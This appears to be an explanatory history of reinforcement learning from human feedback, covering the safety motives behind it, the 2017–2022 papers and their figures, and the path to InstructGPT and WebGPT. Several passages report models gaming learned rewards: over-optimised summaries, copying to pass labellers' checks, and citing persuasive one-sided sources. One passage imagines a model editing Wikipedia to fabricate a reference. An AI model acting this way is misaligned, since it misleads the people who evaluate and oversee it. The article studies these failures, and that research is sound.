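# The careers of the safety researchers who developed learning from human feedback, and their later verdicts on that work

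## Why did safety researchers start training AI on human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model to produce outputs that score well under a reward learned from human judgments. A small group of researchers, most of them at the AI company OpenAI, developed it between 2017 and 2022. They began with video games and simulated robots and moved on to language models, which generate text by predicting what comes next. The four main papers, published in 2017, 2019, 2020 and 2022, had 29 authors in total. Companies later adopted the method in training commercial chatbots. The researchers who started the work worried that people might lose control of AI systems much more powerful than chatbots, and they saw training on human judgments as a first step towards preventing that.

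### Why not write the goal down?

Suppose someone wants a program to write their emails. Reinforcement learning trains the program by trial and error. The program writes an email, the email gets a score, and the training process adjusts the program to make high-scoring emails more likely. Someone has to decide where the score comes from. A programmer might count replies, since a good email usually gets one. But false alarms also get replies, and so do confusing messages, because the recipient has to ask what they mean. As the program gets better at raising the count, it will send more of these emails, which score well under the programmer's rule even though nobody wants them.

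Researchers use "alignment" for the general problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, and "capabilities" for what a system is able to do, whether or not it does what people intend. The email program is capable, because it does get replies, but it is badly aligned. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. It traced some of them to the same flaw as the email program's, a wrong objective function (the formula that defines the score). Three of the six people who wrote it, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and John Schulman, later co-wrote papers on human feedback.

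Christiano worried about the same mistake on the scale of a whole society. In 2018 he pointed out that developers can easily train a system to raise profits, website visits, or the number of users who press a button to say the AI did well. He argued that if machines come to make most decisions, the world will fill up with whatever scores well on those measures. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse on average, counting the outcomes in which all goes well.

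RLHF replaces the programmer's formula with people's choices. In the email case, a person reads many pairs of drafts and picks the better one in each. Developers use those choices to train a reward model, a network that predicts which output people would prefer. The reward model can score far more drafts than any person could read, and reinforcement learning trains the email program to write drafts that score well. A simpler option is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the program to imitate examples of good emails, without a reward. Both techniques are part of post-training, which covers everything developers do to turn a language model into a usable product after it has learned to predict text.

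Christiano used emails to explain the limits of human choices in an interview on AXRP. He could say which of two drafts to a friend he liked, but an AI that had sent a hundred billion emails might know much better than he did which one would get an answer. He could wait for his friend's reply before judging, or even look back after three years and ask how the AI's decisions had affected the friendship. Waiting would make his verdict better informed, but it would also give the system more room to manipulate the evidence. He thought a person would find it very hard to say which of two drafts of an infrastructure bill was better. From the beginning, Christiano and his colleagues were aiming at scalable oversight, the field's name for methods, often using other AI systems, of judging AI work that people cannot easily check unaided.

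### The case for starting with human judgments

Christiano published his first post on the idea in 2015, while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. According to *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, he was writing a blog on what he then called AI control, with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large technological risks.

Christiano's early post *Efficient feedback*, on the website Arbital, outlines most of the later method. It concerns a system that answers questions. The usual way to train one was to collect human answers and have the system copy them. Christiano objected that this gives no credit to a good answer that differs from the human one. A system trained this way also won't learn to do better than people at tasks that are easy for it, or to say it doesn't know something that every person knows. So he proposed letting the system produce its own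 answers and having people score them. But the answers change as the system changes, so people have to keep scoring new ones. To reduce that work, he proposed training a second system, an evaluator, alongside the first to predict the human ratings. He leaned towards asking people to compare answers instead of grading them, because a fixed grading scale goes out of date as the answers improve.

He gave two reasons why this mattered for safety. He thought training with more human involvement was easier to control, so making that involvement cheaper would help the safer approaches compete. He also thought the expense was already a serious obstacle to practical research on many parts of the control problem.

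Inverse reinforcement learning, an alternative that several academic groups favoured, is a way to infer what people want from what they do. Christiano argued in 2018 and again in 2021 that this is difficult because people make mistakes. The system has to distinguish actions that reflect a person's values from errors the person would like to be rid of, and no data cleanly separates the two. Asking someone to choose between two outputs does not remove human error, but it relies on the much simpler assumption that the person can tell which is better. For this reason Christiano called it "the most basic thing you can do" on AXRP, though he did not think it was the best method.

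The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that had worked on the danger for longer, disagreed more fundamentally. Its researchers thought that nobody could align a powerful system built with machine learning, and that the field first needed a better theory of rational agents. Christiano answered in 2016 that developers might reach human-level AI by scaling up existing techniques, without any fundamentally new idea. He put the chance above 10%. In that case, safety researchers already knew roughly what they had to make safe and could begin. It bothered him that none of the existing proposals was developed enough for anyone to write the code, but people could build a reward model trained on comparisons.

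It was also a component of more ambitious plans. Three of them recur in the group's writing, all meant for tasks that a person cannot judge alone:

- **Iterated amplification.** A person trains a weak AI, then uses several copies of it as assistants while training a slightly stronger one, and repeats the process. The hope is that the person and the assistants together always stay ahead of the system they are training.
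- **Debate.** Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and each tries to expose the flaws in the other's case. Training rewards the winner, which is useful only if honest arguments are the easiest to defend.
- **Recursive reward modelling.** Developers use human feedback to train assistants on tasks that people can judge. Those assistants then help people to judge harder tasks, and the new judgments train the next round of assistants.

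All three plans need a system that learns from scarce and expensive human judgments. In 2018, Christiano explained that a human judge could not rule on every practice round of debate, so developers would have to train models to stand in for the judge, which is what a reward model does. The third plan came from the AI company DeepMind, where Jan Leike led the work on *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). It starts with the same two steps as RLHF, learning a reward function from a user's feedback and then training a system to score highly on it.

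Christiano recalled in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that most of the machine learning researchers he had talked to before 2017, and many alignment researchers, thought it impractical to train AI on costly human evaluations. They therefore saw little point in discussing what might go wrong with it later. He was defending his own work, two months after the release of ChatGPT, but older documents are consistent with his account. Cost is the main obstacle in the Arbital post. In the abstract of the first big paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues answered that objection by presenting a method that reduced human labour enough for practical use with the best systems of the day. In 2018 Christiano was still saying that machine learning researchers found debate interesting but would wait to see whether anyone built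 it.

By 2022 safety researchers were giving two further reasons for the early work. AI laboratories preferred rewards that a computer could calculate by itself, such as points in a game, and a working alternative might change that. Researchers would also need a baseline to compare more sophisticated methods against, and plain human feedback was the obvious choice.

Christiano said in 2018 that competition was, in a sense, the only reason there was a problem at all. If safe systems worked less well than unsafe ones, somebody would deploy the unsafe ones and get ahead. He therefore wanted aligned AI to be as effective as any other AI, and he told AXRP that he cared about this much more than Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known thinker at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did. A method that met this requirement would also be attractive to anyone with a product to sell, whatever they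 thought about safety.

Safety researchers pursued this work without assuming that human feedback would be enough. In 2018, Christiano said he did not know whether debates favour true answers over answers that are merely easy to defend. He also reported that some critics thought amplification was hopeless, while others thought safety would be easy enough to make it unnecessary.

### The team from 2015 to 2021

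Christiano finished his doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and went to work full-time at OpenAI, where Amodei was his manager. He considered starting with artificial feedback, in which a program plays the part of the human, to show that a system could learn from a practical amount of it. Amodei persuaded him that using real people would be more convincing. They wrote the resulting paper with researchers at DeepMind, including Leike and Shane Legg, and with Tom Brown of Google Brain, Google's AI research group. Christiano and colleagues reported that they had trained systems to perform new behaviours with about an hour of human time. People considering entering the field were hearing about the project within weeks. *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), a podcast interview from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, lists the paper among its reading and Christiano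 as one of Amodei's colleagues on safety work.

The group turned to language next because the questions that worried them are mostly expressed in words. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, helped Christiano build a prototype on an older type of language model, but the results did not justify a larger version. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time. He wanted to start with human feedback and then go beyond it with debate, and he was more convinced than Christiano that they should use language models for this work. In 2018 Irving started a larger team to fine-tune language models, which completed its first human-feedback project in 2019. Christiano had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of amplification by the end of that year. By his own reckoning, both estimates were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

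OpenAI counted training on human feedback as safety work. In his April 2019 talk *Safety at OpenAI*, Irving showed the organisation in three parts: Capability, Safety and Policy. Safety had four teams, which were Clarity, Foresight, Robustness and Irving's own team, Reflection.

Amodei managed the first project, and Irving led the work after him. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the language team. Under Christiano, the team produced the 2020 paper, and some members started applying the results to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe eventually led that effort, which became a separate team. At the start of 2021, Christiano left OpenAI to return to theory, and Leike, who had joined OpenAI by then, took charge.

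These researchers had very different amounts of experience. Irving was a senior hire. He had a Stanford doctorate in computer science and had co-led a project on automated theorem proving at Google Brain, and before that he had worked at Pixar, according to *Geoffrey Irving*, a biography on the website of the AI safety organisation LawZero. The biography also lists his screen credits on *Ratatouille* and *WALL•E*. Amodei also came from Google Brain, and Schulman was at OpenAI by 2016. Christiano had just finished his doctorate, but the research plan was largely his.

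Daniel Ziegler dropped out of a machine learning doctorate at Stanford and applied to OpenAI as an engineer, as Wiblin and Harris (2018) recount in *PhD or programming*. He prepared for the interview for about six weeks, whereas the doctorate might have taken six years, and 80,000 Hours reported his view that many others could do the same. Ziegler became first author of the 2019 paper. The project taught people in his position how to make large language models do what people ask, a skill that would soon become very valuable to employers with no particular interest in scalable oversight.

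Work on the larger plan went slowly. In AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (July 2022), the host asked what had happened to debate, and Irving replied that he was still building up towards it. He has kept working on the problem since, including as chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute, and 80,000 Hours now introduces him as cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that works on aligning AI more intelligent than people. Some of his old colleagues took very different jobs, and the method the group had built as groundwork went into products used by people who had never heard of amplification or debate.

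## How did the method work, and what did the main papers find?

In RLHF, developers collect people's comparisons of a model's outputs, fit a reward model to those comparisons, and train the original model to score highly on the reward model. They can repeat these steps several times, because a better model gives people new outputs to compare. The papers on language start with a language model, and the two later ones also use supervised fine-tuning on examples of the task.

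### Turning choices into a score

The comparisons are harder than they sound. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) includes one that divided the labellers, the contractors who make these judgments. They compared two summaries of a Reddit post by a woman who was shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother had left when she was 14, and she was afraid of crying in front of her future mother-in-law. The first summary said she had doubts about trying on dresses and about her bridal party, which misstates her worry. The second said only that she was going to turn into a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law, which leaves out most of the post. Four labellers chose the first and three chose the second.

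All four papers still used reward models trained on comparisons rather than scores. Christiano and colleagues found that people were more consistent when comparing than when scoring. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had tried scores from 1 to 10 for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), but the scores drifted as the model changed, a problem Christiano had predicted in his Arbital post. Two good labellers would also use the scale differently, which made it hard to tell who was labelling badly.

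The reward model reads an input and an output and returns a single number. Developers train it by minimising this quantity, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −ln σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

- x is the input, such as a Reddit post.
- a is the output that the person preferred, and b is the one they rejected.
- r(x, a) and r(x, b) are the reward model's scores for the two outputs.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.
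- ln is the natural logarithm.

The part after the logarithm is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person will prefer a to b, which depends only on the gap between their scores. Christiano and his co-authors compared these scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points predicts how often the stronger player wins.

Suppose the reward model scores one summary 1.5 and another 0.5. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeller will choose the first summary. The loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, if the labeller chooses the first, and −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, if the labeller chooses the second, in which case training makes a larger correction to the scores.

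The papers vary this recipe slightly. The 2017 version allows for a 10% chance that the person answered at random, because people make slips even when one option is obviously better. In 2019, labellers picked the best of four outputs, to get more use out of each input they read. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine outputs at a time, so each ranking contained between 6 and 36 pairs.

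### Training against the score

The three language papers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for the reinforcement learning. This algorithm, which Schulman and others had published in 2017, limits how much the model changes in each update. In the 2019 paper, the model produced 2 million outputs during this training, while the reward model learned from at most 60,000 human choices.

But a reward model has seen only a narrow range of outputs, and its scores for anything very different are unreliable. Reinforcement learning will find those outputs if they happen to score well. The language papers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

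R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

- y is the output, and R(x, y) is the final reward that the algorithm tries to raise.
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score, as before.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes y when it is given x.
- ρ(y|x) is the probability that the starting model would have written the same thing.
- β is a number that sets the strength of the penalty.

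Averaged over the model's outputs, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

With β = 0.05, the value in the main runs of 2020, the penalty can reverse the reward model's ranking of two summaries of the same post. The first summary might score 2.0, but the starting model would have written it one time in a billion, and the trained model writes it one time in a thousand. The natural logarithm of that ratio, a million, is 13.8, so the penalty is 0.05 × 13.8, or 0.69, and the final reward is 1.31. The second summary might score only 1.6, but the trained model is just ten times more likely to write it than the starting model was. Its penalty is 0.05 × 2.3, or 0.12, which leaves it with the higher final reward, 1.48.

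Ziegler and colleagues tested what happens without the penalty, using a program in place of the human to reward cheerful text. Given a passage about a woman in love, the model continued it with strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". It used words that the program scored as positive but no longer wrote coherent English.

They also worked out what perfect training would produce for a fixed reward. The ideal model's probability for each output is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so the probabilities add up to one. With β at 0.05, one extra point of reward multiplies an output's odds by e^20, or nearly 500 million. The penalty can therefore limit the effect of small errors in the reward model, but not of large ones.

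### First results in games and prose

The experiments grew quickly in scale between 2017 and 2022. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a network, and their count is a rough measure of its size.

| Paper | Tasks | Human data | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games | 700 comparisons per robotics task, 5,500 per game | Networks for control and game-playing |
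| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Continuing stories in a given style; summarising news and Reddit posts | 5,000 choices per style, up to 60,000 per summary task | 774 million parameters |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Summarising Reddit posts | 64,832 comparisons | 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Following written instructions | About 13,000 prompts with example answers, 33,000 with ranked outputs | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters |

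In the 2017 experiments, people watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and chose the better one, usually within five seconds. On the simulated robots, training on 700 of these choices worked nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the true score. The Atari results were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than training on the game's own points with the same kind of algorithm. The system rarely overtook a car by chance, but labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking one. In Qbert, the system trained on human choices never got past the first level, and the researchers suspected that short clips of the game were too confusing to judge.

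They then tried behaviours for which no score existed. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips and land upright. It is not clear how anyone would write a formula to score that. They estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 labels cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, so human feedback was affordable, at least for tasks that a person can judge in seconds. The evidence for any single game is weaker, because each result with real human feedback came from one training run.

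Christiano and colleagues also reported problems when they gathered all the comparisons at the start. In Pong, the reward model sometimes captured only part of the game, so the system learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as the system changes.

In 2019 the team moved to text, using OpenAI's language model GPT-2. On the style tasks, when the reward model learned from 5,000 choices, labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerful text and 86% of the time for vivid description. Using 20,000 choices did not improve the results.

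The results on summaries looked even better, but the researchers did not believe them. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to ones written by people for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the model was mostly copying, and lifted whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. A program that just copied the first three sentences of each text beat the model in 55% of comparisons on Reddit and 60% on news.

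Copying kept most of the summaries accurate. In samples of 30 summaries from each source, the researchers found 26 accurate ones for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning. They had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. They also suspected that some labellers checked only whether a summary was copied, as a quick way to confirm its accuracy, and the model learned to pass that check. Labellers chose the same best output as the researchers only about 40% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, and the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time.

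"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" also describes a training run that went wrong because of a programming error. The error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the model was trained to produce text that people would rate poorly, while still writing fluently. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop a run, like the cord Toyota workers pull to halt the production line.

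### Better labels, and too much training

To fix the labelling, Stiennon and colleagues collected choices in large batches rather than continuously during training, which gave them time to check quality. Labellers received paid training, and the researchers answered their questions in a shared chat room and held video calls about disagreements. Before seeing the original post, labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they would miss once they knew the story. Agreement rose sharply. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73%. Labellers and researchers were choosing between two summaries, so guessing would give 50%, and the figures are not directly comparable with those from 2019.

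Human feedback also improved summaries. In 61% of comparisons, people preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to those Reddit users had written for their own posts. For a model ten times as large, with supervised fine-tuning but no human feedback, the figure was 43%. Part of the advantage came from the human-feedback models' longer summaries, but after a correction for length, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time. That model also wrote good summaries of news articles, although it had been trained to summarize only Reddit posts.

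This comparison favours human feedback in one respect. The supervised model learned from whatever Reddit users had written, while the model trained on human feedback drew on thousands of hours of carefully managed labelling. A fair test would have spent the same labour on writing excellent example summaries. The researchers acknowledged this but said they could not afford it, which left room for a later dispute about whether supervised methods could have done the same job.

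Their most important finding for safety came from deliberately training models too hard. They trained a series of models against an early version of the reward model, varying the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Labellers then compared the results with the human summaries. A little training made the summaries better. With more, the reward model's scores kept rising but labellers liked the summaries less, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries.

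This is over-optimisation, the same fault the email program had. Enough training can exploit a learned score, just as it can exploit a hand-written one. The learned score still worked better than ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts words shared with a reference summary. When the team trained against ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level. A bigger reward model and more comparisons both improved accuracy, though neither makes a reward model safe to optimise without limit. Doubling the model's size raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the number of comparisons raised it by about 1.1.

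The team found that its larger reward model was biased towards long summaries. They asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, some of which made the text shorter. When an edit shortened a summary, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. Training against that model would therefore tend to produce long summaries, including some that people would prefer shorter.

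### Following instructions

The 2022 paper extended the method from one narrow task to almost anything a customer might ask. OpenAI's customers had typed most of the prompts, or written requests, into a test page for its models. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning, then ranked outputs to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters. OpenAI then used PPO to train InstructGPT, which it released to customers.

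Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with plain GPT-3, the language model they had started from. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to GPT-3 with 175 billion. But GPT-3 had learned only to continue text. In an example that the researchers picked, a prompt in French asks for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 wrote a list of further writing assignments, and InstructGPT wrote the story. When the researchers put some worked examples before each request to show GPT-3 the pattern, labellers preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time.

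Labellers also compared the largest InstructGPT with a 175-billion-parameter model that had the supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, and they preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time. This figure is a better measure of what the rankings, the reward model and PPO added than the 85% figure, which also includes the effect of the example answers. It doesn't show whether more example answers would have closed the gap, because InstructGPT's training used tens of thousands of ranked prompts that the supervised model's training did not.

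On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. This advantage disappeared without the instruction, and InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be offensive. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. The researchers thought its greatest limitation might be that it usually did what the user asked even when this could cause harm. They had told labellers to put helpfulness first during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

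InstructGPT also sometimes accepted false premises and hedged on simple questions. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it listed several theories. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. The team suspected that the model hedged because labellers had been told to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and the reward model had learned this preference.

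Training on human preferences also made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. The paper calls such a loss an "alignment tax", meaning performance lost in making a model do what people intend. The researchers removed most of it by mixing ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning. They also tried a drift penalty a hundred times the usual strength, but the losses remained. The low tax mattered to them because of the competitive pressure that Christiano had described in 2018.

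By then, the method also took little computing compared with training the underlying model. Training the largest InstructGPT with PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days, while training GPT-3 had taken 3,640. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second.

These results come from an earlier period of post-training. By 2026, developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing code that must pass tests, and they train models to work through long tasks as agents. AI systems give much of the feedback that once came from contractors, and human comparisons are one of many inputs to training.

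### What the researchers learned to do

Researchers who worked on these papers learned how to run a labelling operation, which included writing instructions that did not reward the wrong thing, as those that left out copying had done, and noticing when labellers' standards slipped. In 2019 the team often discovered bad data well after training had finished. By 2020 the researchers were doing many comparisons themselves before hiring anyone, and they dismissed the labellers who performed worst. They also found that dropping the choices labellers felt unsure about usually made the reward model less accurate.

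Stiennon and colleagues trained between three and ten versions of the reward model, with different random starting points and data orders, and kept the best. The InstructGPT team found that if they shuffled all the pairs from their rankings together, the reward model memorised them in a single pass. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each prompt at once.

Reinforcement learning on language models was unstable, and researchers learned to stabilize it mostly by trial and error. PPO uses an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect. In 2020 the team found that this network had to be separate from the language model, or early training would damage what the model had already learned. The strength of the penalty, β, also needed tuning. For InstructGPT, values around 0.01 to 0.02 worked best, and both 0 and 2 gave poor results. Reward models with 175 billion parameters were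 less stable in training, which was one reason for using a smaller one.

Testing the models with people also took skill, because if the same labellers train a model and judge it, a high score may show only that the model has learned their habits. Ziegler and colleagues warned about this and published samples so that readers could judge the results. The 2022 team hired a second group of labellers who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. The team also tested the models on prompts from customers whose data it had kept out of training.

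Safety teams wanted people with these skills for their work on debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling. Over-optimisation also gave them a small, measurable example of the failure they feared in more powerful systems. Product teams wanted the same people because customers liked the results. Ouyang and colleagues argued that, for their customers' tasks, aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. The 2019 paper had already said that learning from human judgments mattered for both capability and safety, and named dialogue as a task that particularly needed it.

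In 2022, the InstructGPT labellers had to weigh helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, which was the research team's working definition of alignment. For borderline cases, they were instructed to ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

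## How did the work pass from a safety team into products?

In January 2021, four months after OpenAI's safety researchers published their results on summaries, the company gave some customers models that members of the same group had trained to follow instructions. It released ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI's own papers and posts document most of the steps in between. Richard Ngo's essay *What just happened?* (2026) is a major source on the arguments inside the company. Ngo worked on safety at DeepMind from 2018 and joined OpenAI in 2021. He witnessed some of the events he describes and heard about others from colleagues.

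### From summaries to customers' requests

Stiennon and colleagues submitted their paper on 2 September 2020. In the accompanying OpenAI post, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the team gave two reasons for the work. The long-term reason was safety, because they thought it would become very important for powerful models to pursue what people care about. In the short term, they wanted to see whether human feedback could make models better at useful tasks.

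"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" also made what was in effect a commercial argument. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to one AI chip running for 320 days. But small models trained with human feedback beat much larger ones trained without it, so for a particular task the method was a cheaper way to get good results than building a bigger model.

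Christiano later recalled that the team had polished its summarization models until they seemed ready for production. But labellers gave the summaries a perfect overall score only 45% of the time, and the models wrote as much as the length limit allowed.

The Reflection team had seven members at the end of 2020, and its work now split between the product effort that became Lowe's separate team and a project to summarise whole books. The book project was closer to the original plan for scalable oversight, because few people will read a novel to check a one-page summary, so labellers needed AI help to judge it.

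### InstructGPT reaches customers

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to a model and get text back. To train a model to follow instructions, the team needed example instructions, but it had very few because customers seldom gave GPT-3 any. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to write some, partly based on the plans people had described when applying for access. Supervised fine-tuning on the contractors' example answers produced the first InstructGPT models, which OpenAI deployed in January 2021.

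Customers who tried these models on OpenAI's test page then supplied the real requests the team needed for later versions. OpenAI repeatedly notified them that it might train on what they typed, and the team left out text from customers' finished applications. About 46% of the requests were for a piece of writing, such as a story, another 11% were for ideas, and only 4% were for a summary, the task on which the team had developed its method.

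On 27 January 2022, OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* that InstructGPT models were now the default on its API. They had been in beta for more than a year, which VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic* described as a pilot with selected customers. OpenAI wrote that this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike illustrated the change with a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might start on gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting how such a text would continue on a random web page. InstructGPT replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back.

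The announcement presented RLHF as the core technique, but the models customers got were not quite those in the research paper. In a footnote, OpenAI explained that the deployed versions had learned from the same human data through "a similar but slightly different training method". *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarised further details that OpenAI later published about the model series. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Only its successor, text-davinci-003, had gone through reinforcement learning against a reward model. So for at least part of 2021 and 2022, paying customers used models that had learned from people's answers and ratings without reinforcement learning, which makes it harder to estimate how much RLHF itself added to OpenAI's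 products.

Ouyang and colleagues explained that a safety team would want customers because real use would show which alignment techniques worked, whereas alignment research had mostly consisted of theory, toy problems and public datasets. They accepted that this approach did not address problems that appear only in systems more capable than people. They also knew that companies routinely fine-tune models on human data. In their view, those companies wanted a model that did well at one firm's task, while they wanted to advance the alignment of general-purpose models. Teams with these different purposes could still run exactly the same training.

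In its announcement, OpenAI suggested that training with human feedback "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that people struggled to draw out by wording their prompts carefully. It estimated that this training used less than 2% of the computing and data of GPT-3's original training. Customers get little value from an ability that is hard to draw out, so making the model do what people intend was largely the same job as making it a better product.

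Customers also influenced what the models learned. The researchers pointed out that a customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible, which may not be what those people want. The email program that counted replies had a similar problem. For most of the project, OpenAI picked its customers from a waiting list that had started with its employees' contacts.

### One paper, several departments

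Twenty people from several parts of OpenAI wrote the InstructGPT paper. Peter Welinder and Fraser Kelton worked on products, and Sandhini Agarwal and Pamela Mishkin on policy. The nine primary authors included Mishkin, Ouyang, Lowe, Leike and Christiano. Two authors had already left, Christiano for the Alignment Research Center and Amanda Askell for Anthropic, the AI company Amodei co-founded. The acknowledgements list OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its supercomputing team among those who helped with the infrastructure to train and deploy the models. Lowe and Leike, the two team leads, signed the public announcement.

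A note on the paper's first page describes the whole project as the work of the Alignment team, which was Reflection's new name. This seems to conflict with Christiano's memory that Lowe's group became a separate team. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher and co-author of the paper, offered a way to reconcile the two accounts in 2022. He explained that OpenAI had teams for two kinds of alignment. Practical alignment meant making the models OpenAI had deployed behave as well as possible. Scalable alignment meant finding methods for models too capable for people to supervise, which might still work for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He added that the teams worked closely together. InstructGPT fits his description of practical alignment, and the book summaries fit his description of scalable alignment.

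Hilton estimated that OpenAI then had about 100 researchers working on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy, not counting staff working on commercial applications. He thought OpenAI released models both to earn revenue and to learn about safety. He was defending his employer, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had reviewed a draft. Some readers disputed the figure of 30 because they regarded InstructGPT and WebGPT, a project Hilton had helped lead, as capabilities research.

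### WebGPT and the case for honest models

In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could search with Microsoft's Bing, follow links, scroll, and quote passages. It then wrote an answer from those passages and cited them. Contractors used the same browser to answer about 6,000 questions, mostly from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and the model learned to imitate the contractors. People then compared pairs of the model's answers about 21,500 times, and the team trained a reward model on most of those comparisons.

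The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to the contractors' own 56% of the time, and to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time. This version used no reinforcement learning. When the team tried reinforcement learning, people preferred the result to plain imitation 58% of the time, compared with 68% for picking the best of 64. Combining the two methods added little.

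The safety argument was that quoting sources makes a model's answers easier to check. A labeller who reads an answer about, say, the history of swearing cannot tell whether it is true without research, and two careful labellers may reach different conclusions. If the model has to quote its sources, the labeller only has to judge whether they are trustworthy and support the answer. In this small way the model helps people judge its work, as the plans for scalable oversight required.

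The team tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, better than GPT-3 but worse than people. In one example the researchers picked, the question was what happens if you smash a mirror. GPT-3's answer was seven years of bad luck, while WebGPT's was that you might cut yourself and people might be angry.

Citations also created new problems. Training rewarded the model for citing sources that labellers would find convincing, even if those sources were one-sided, and the team already saw signs of this. WebGPT usually accepted whatever a question assumed. Its references could also make a wrong answer look authoritative. Nakano and colleagues suggested debate as a remedy.

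They also discussed the danger of connecting a model to the web. A model that could fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for itself, and reinforcement learning would then reward it for doing so. WebGPT could only search and follow existing links, and the researchers thought it was far too weak to get around that limit. They wanted the standard of proof for safety to rise as models improved. Some safety researchers considered this whole line of work reckless. Christiano replied that he had discussed these risks with the team early on and found the case for them very weak. He believed a convincing case would probably have stopped the project.

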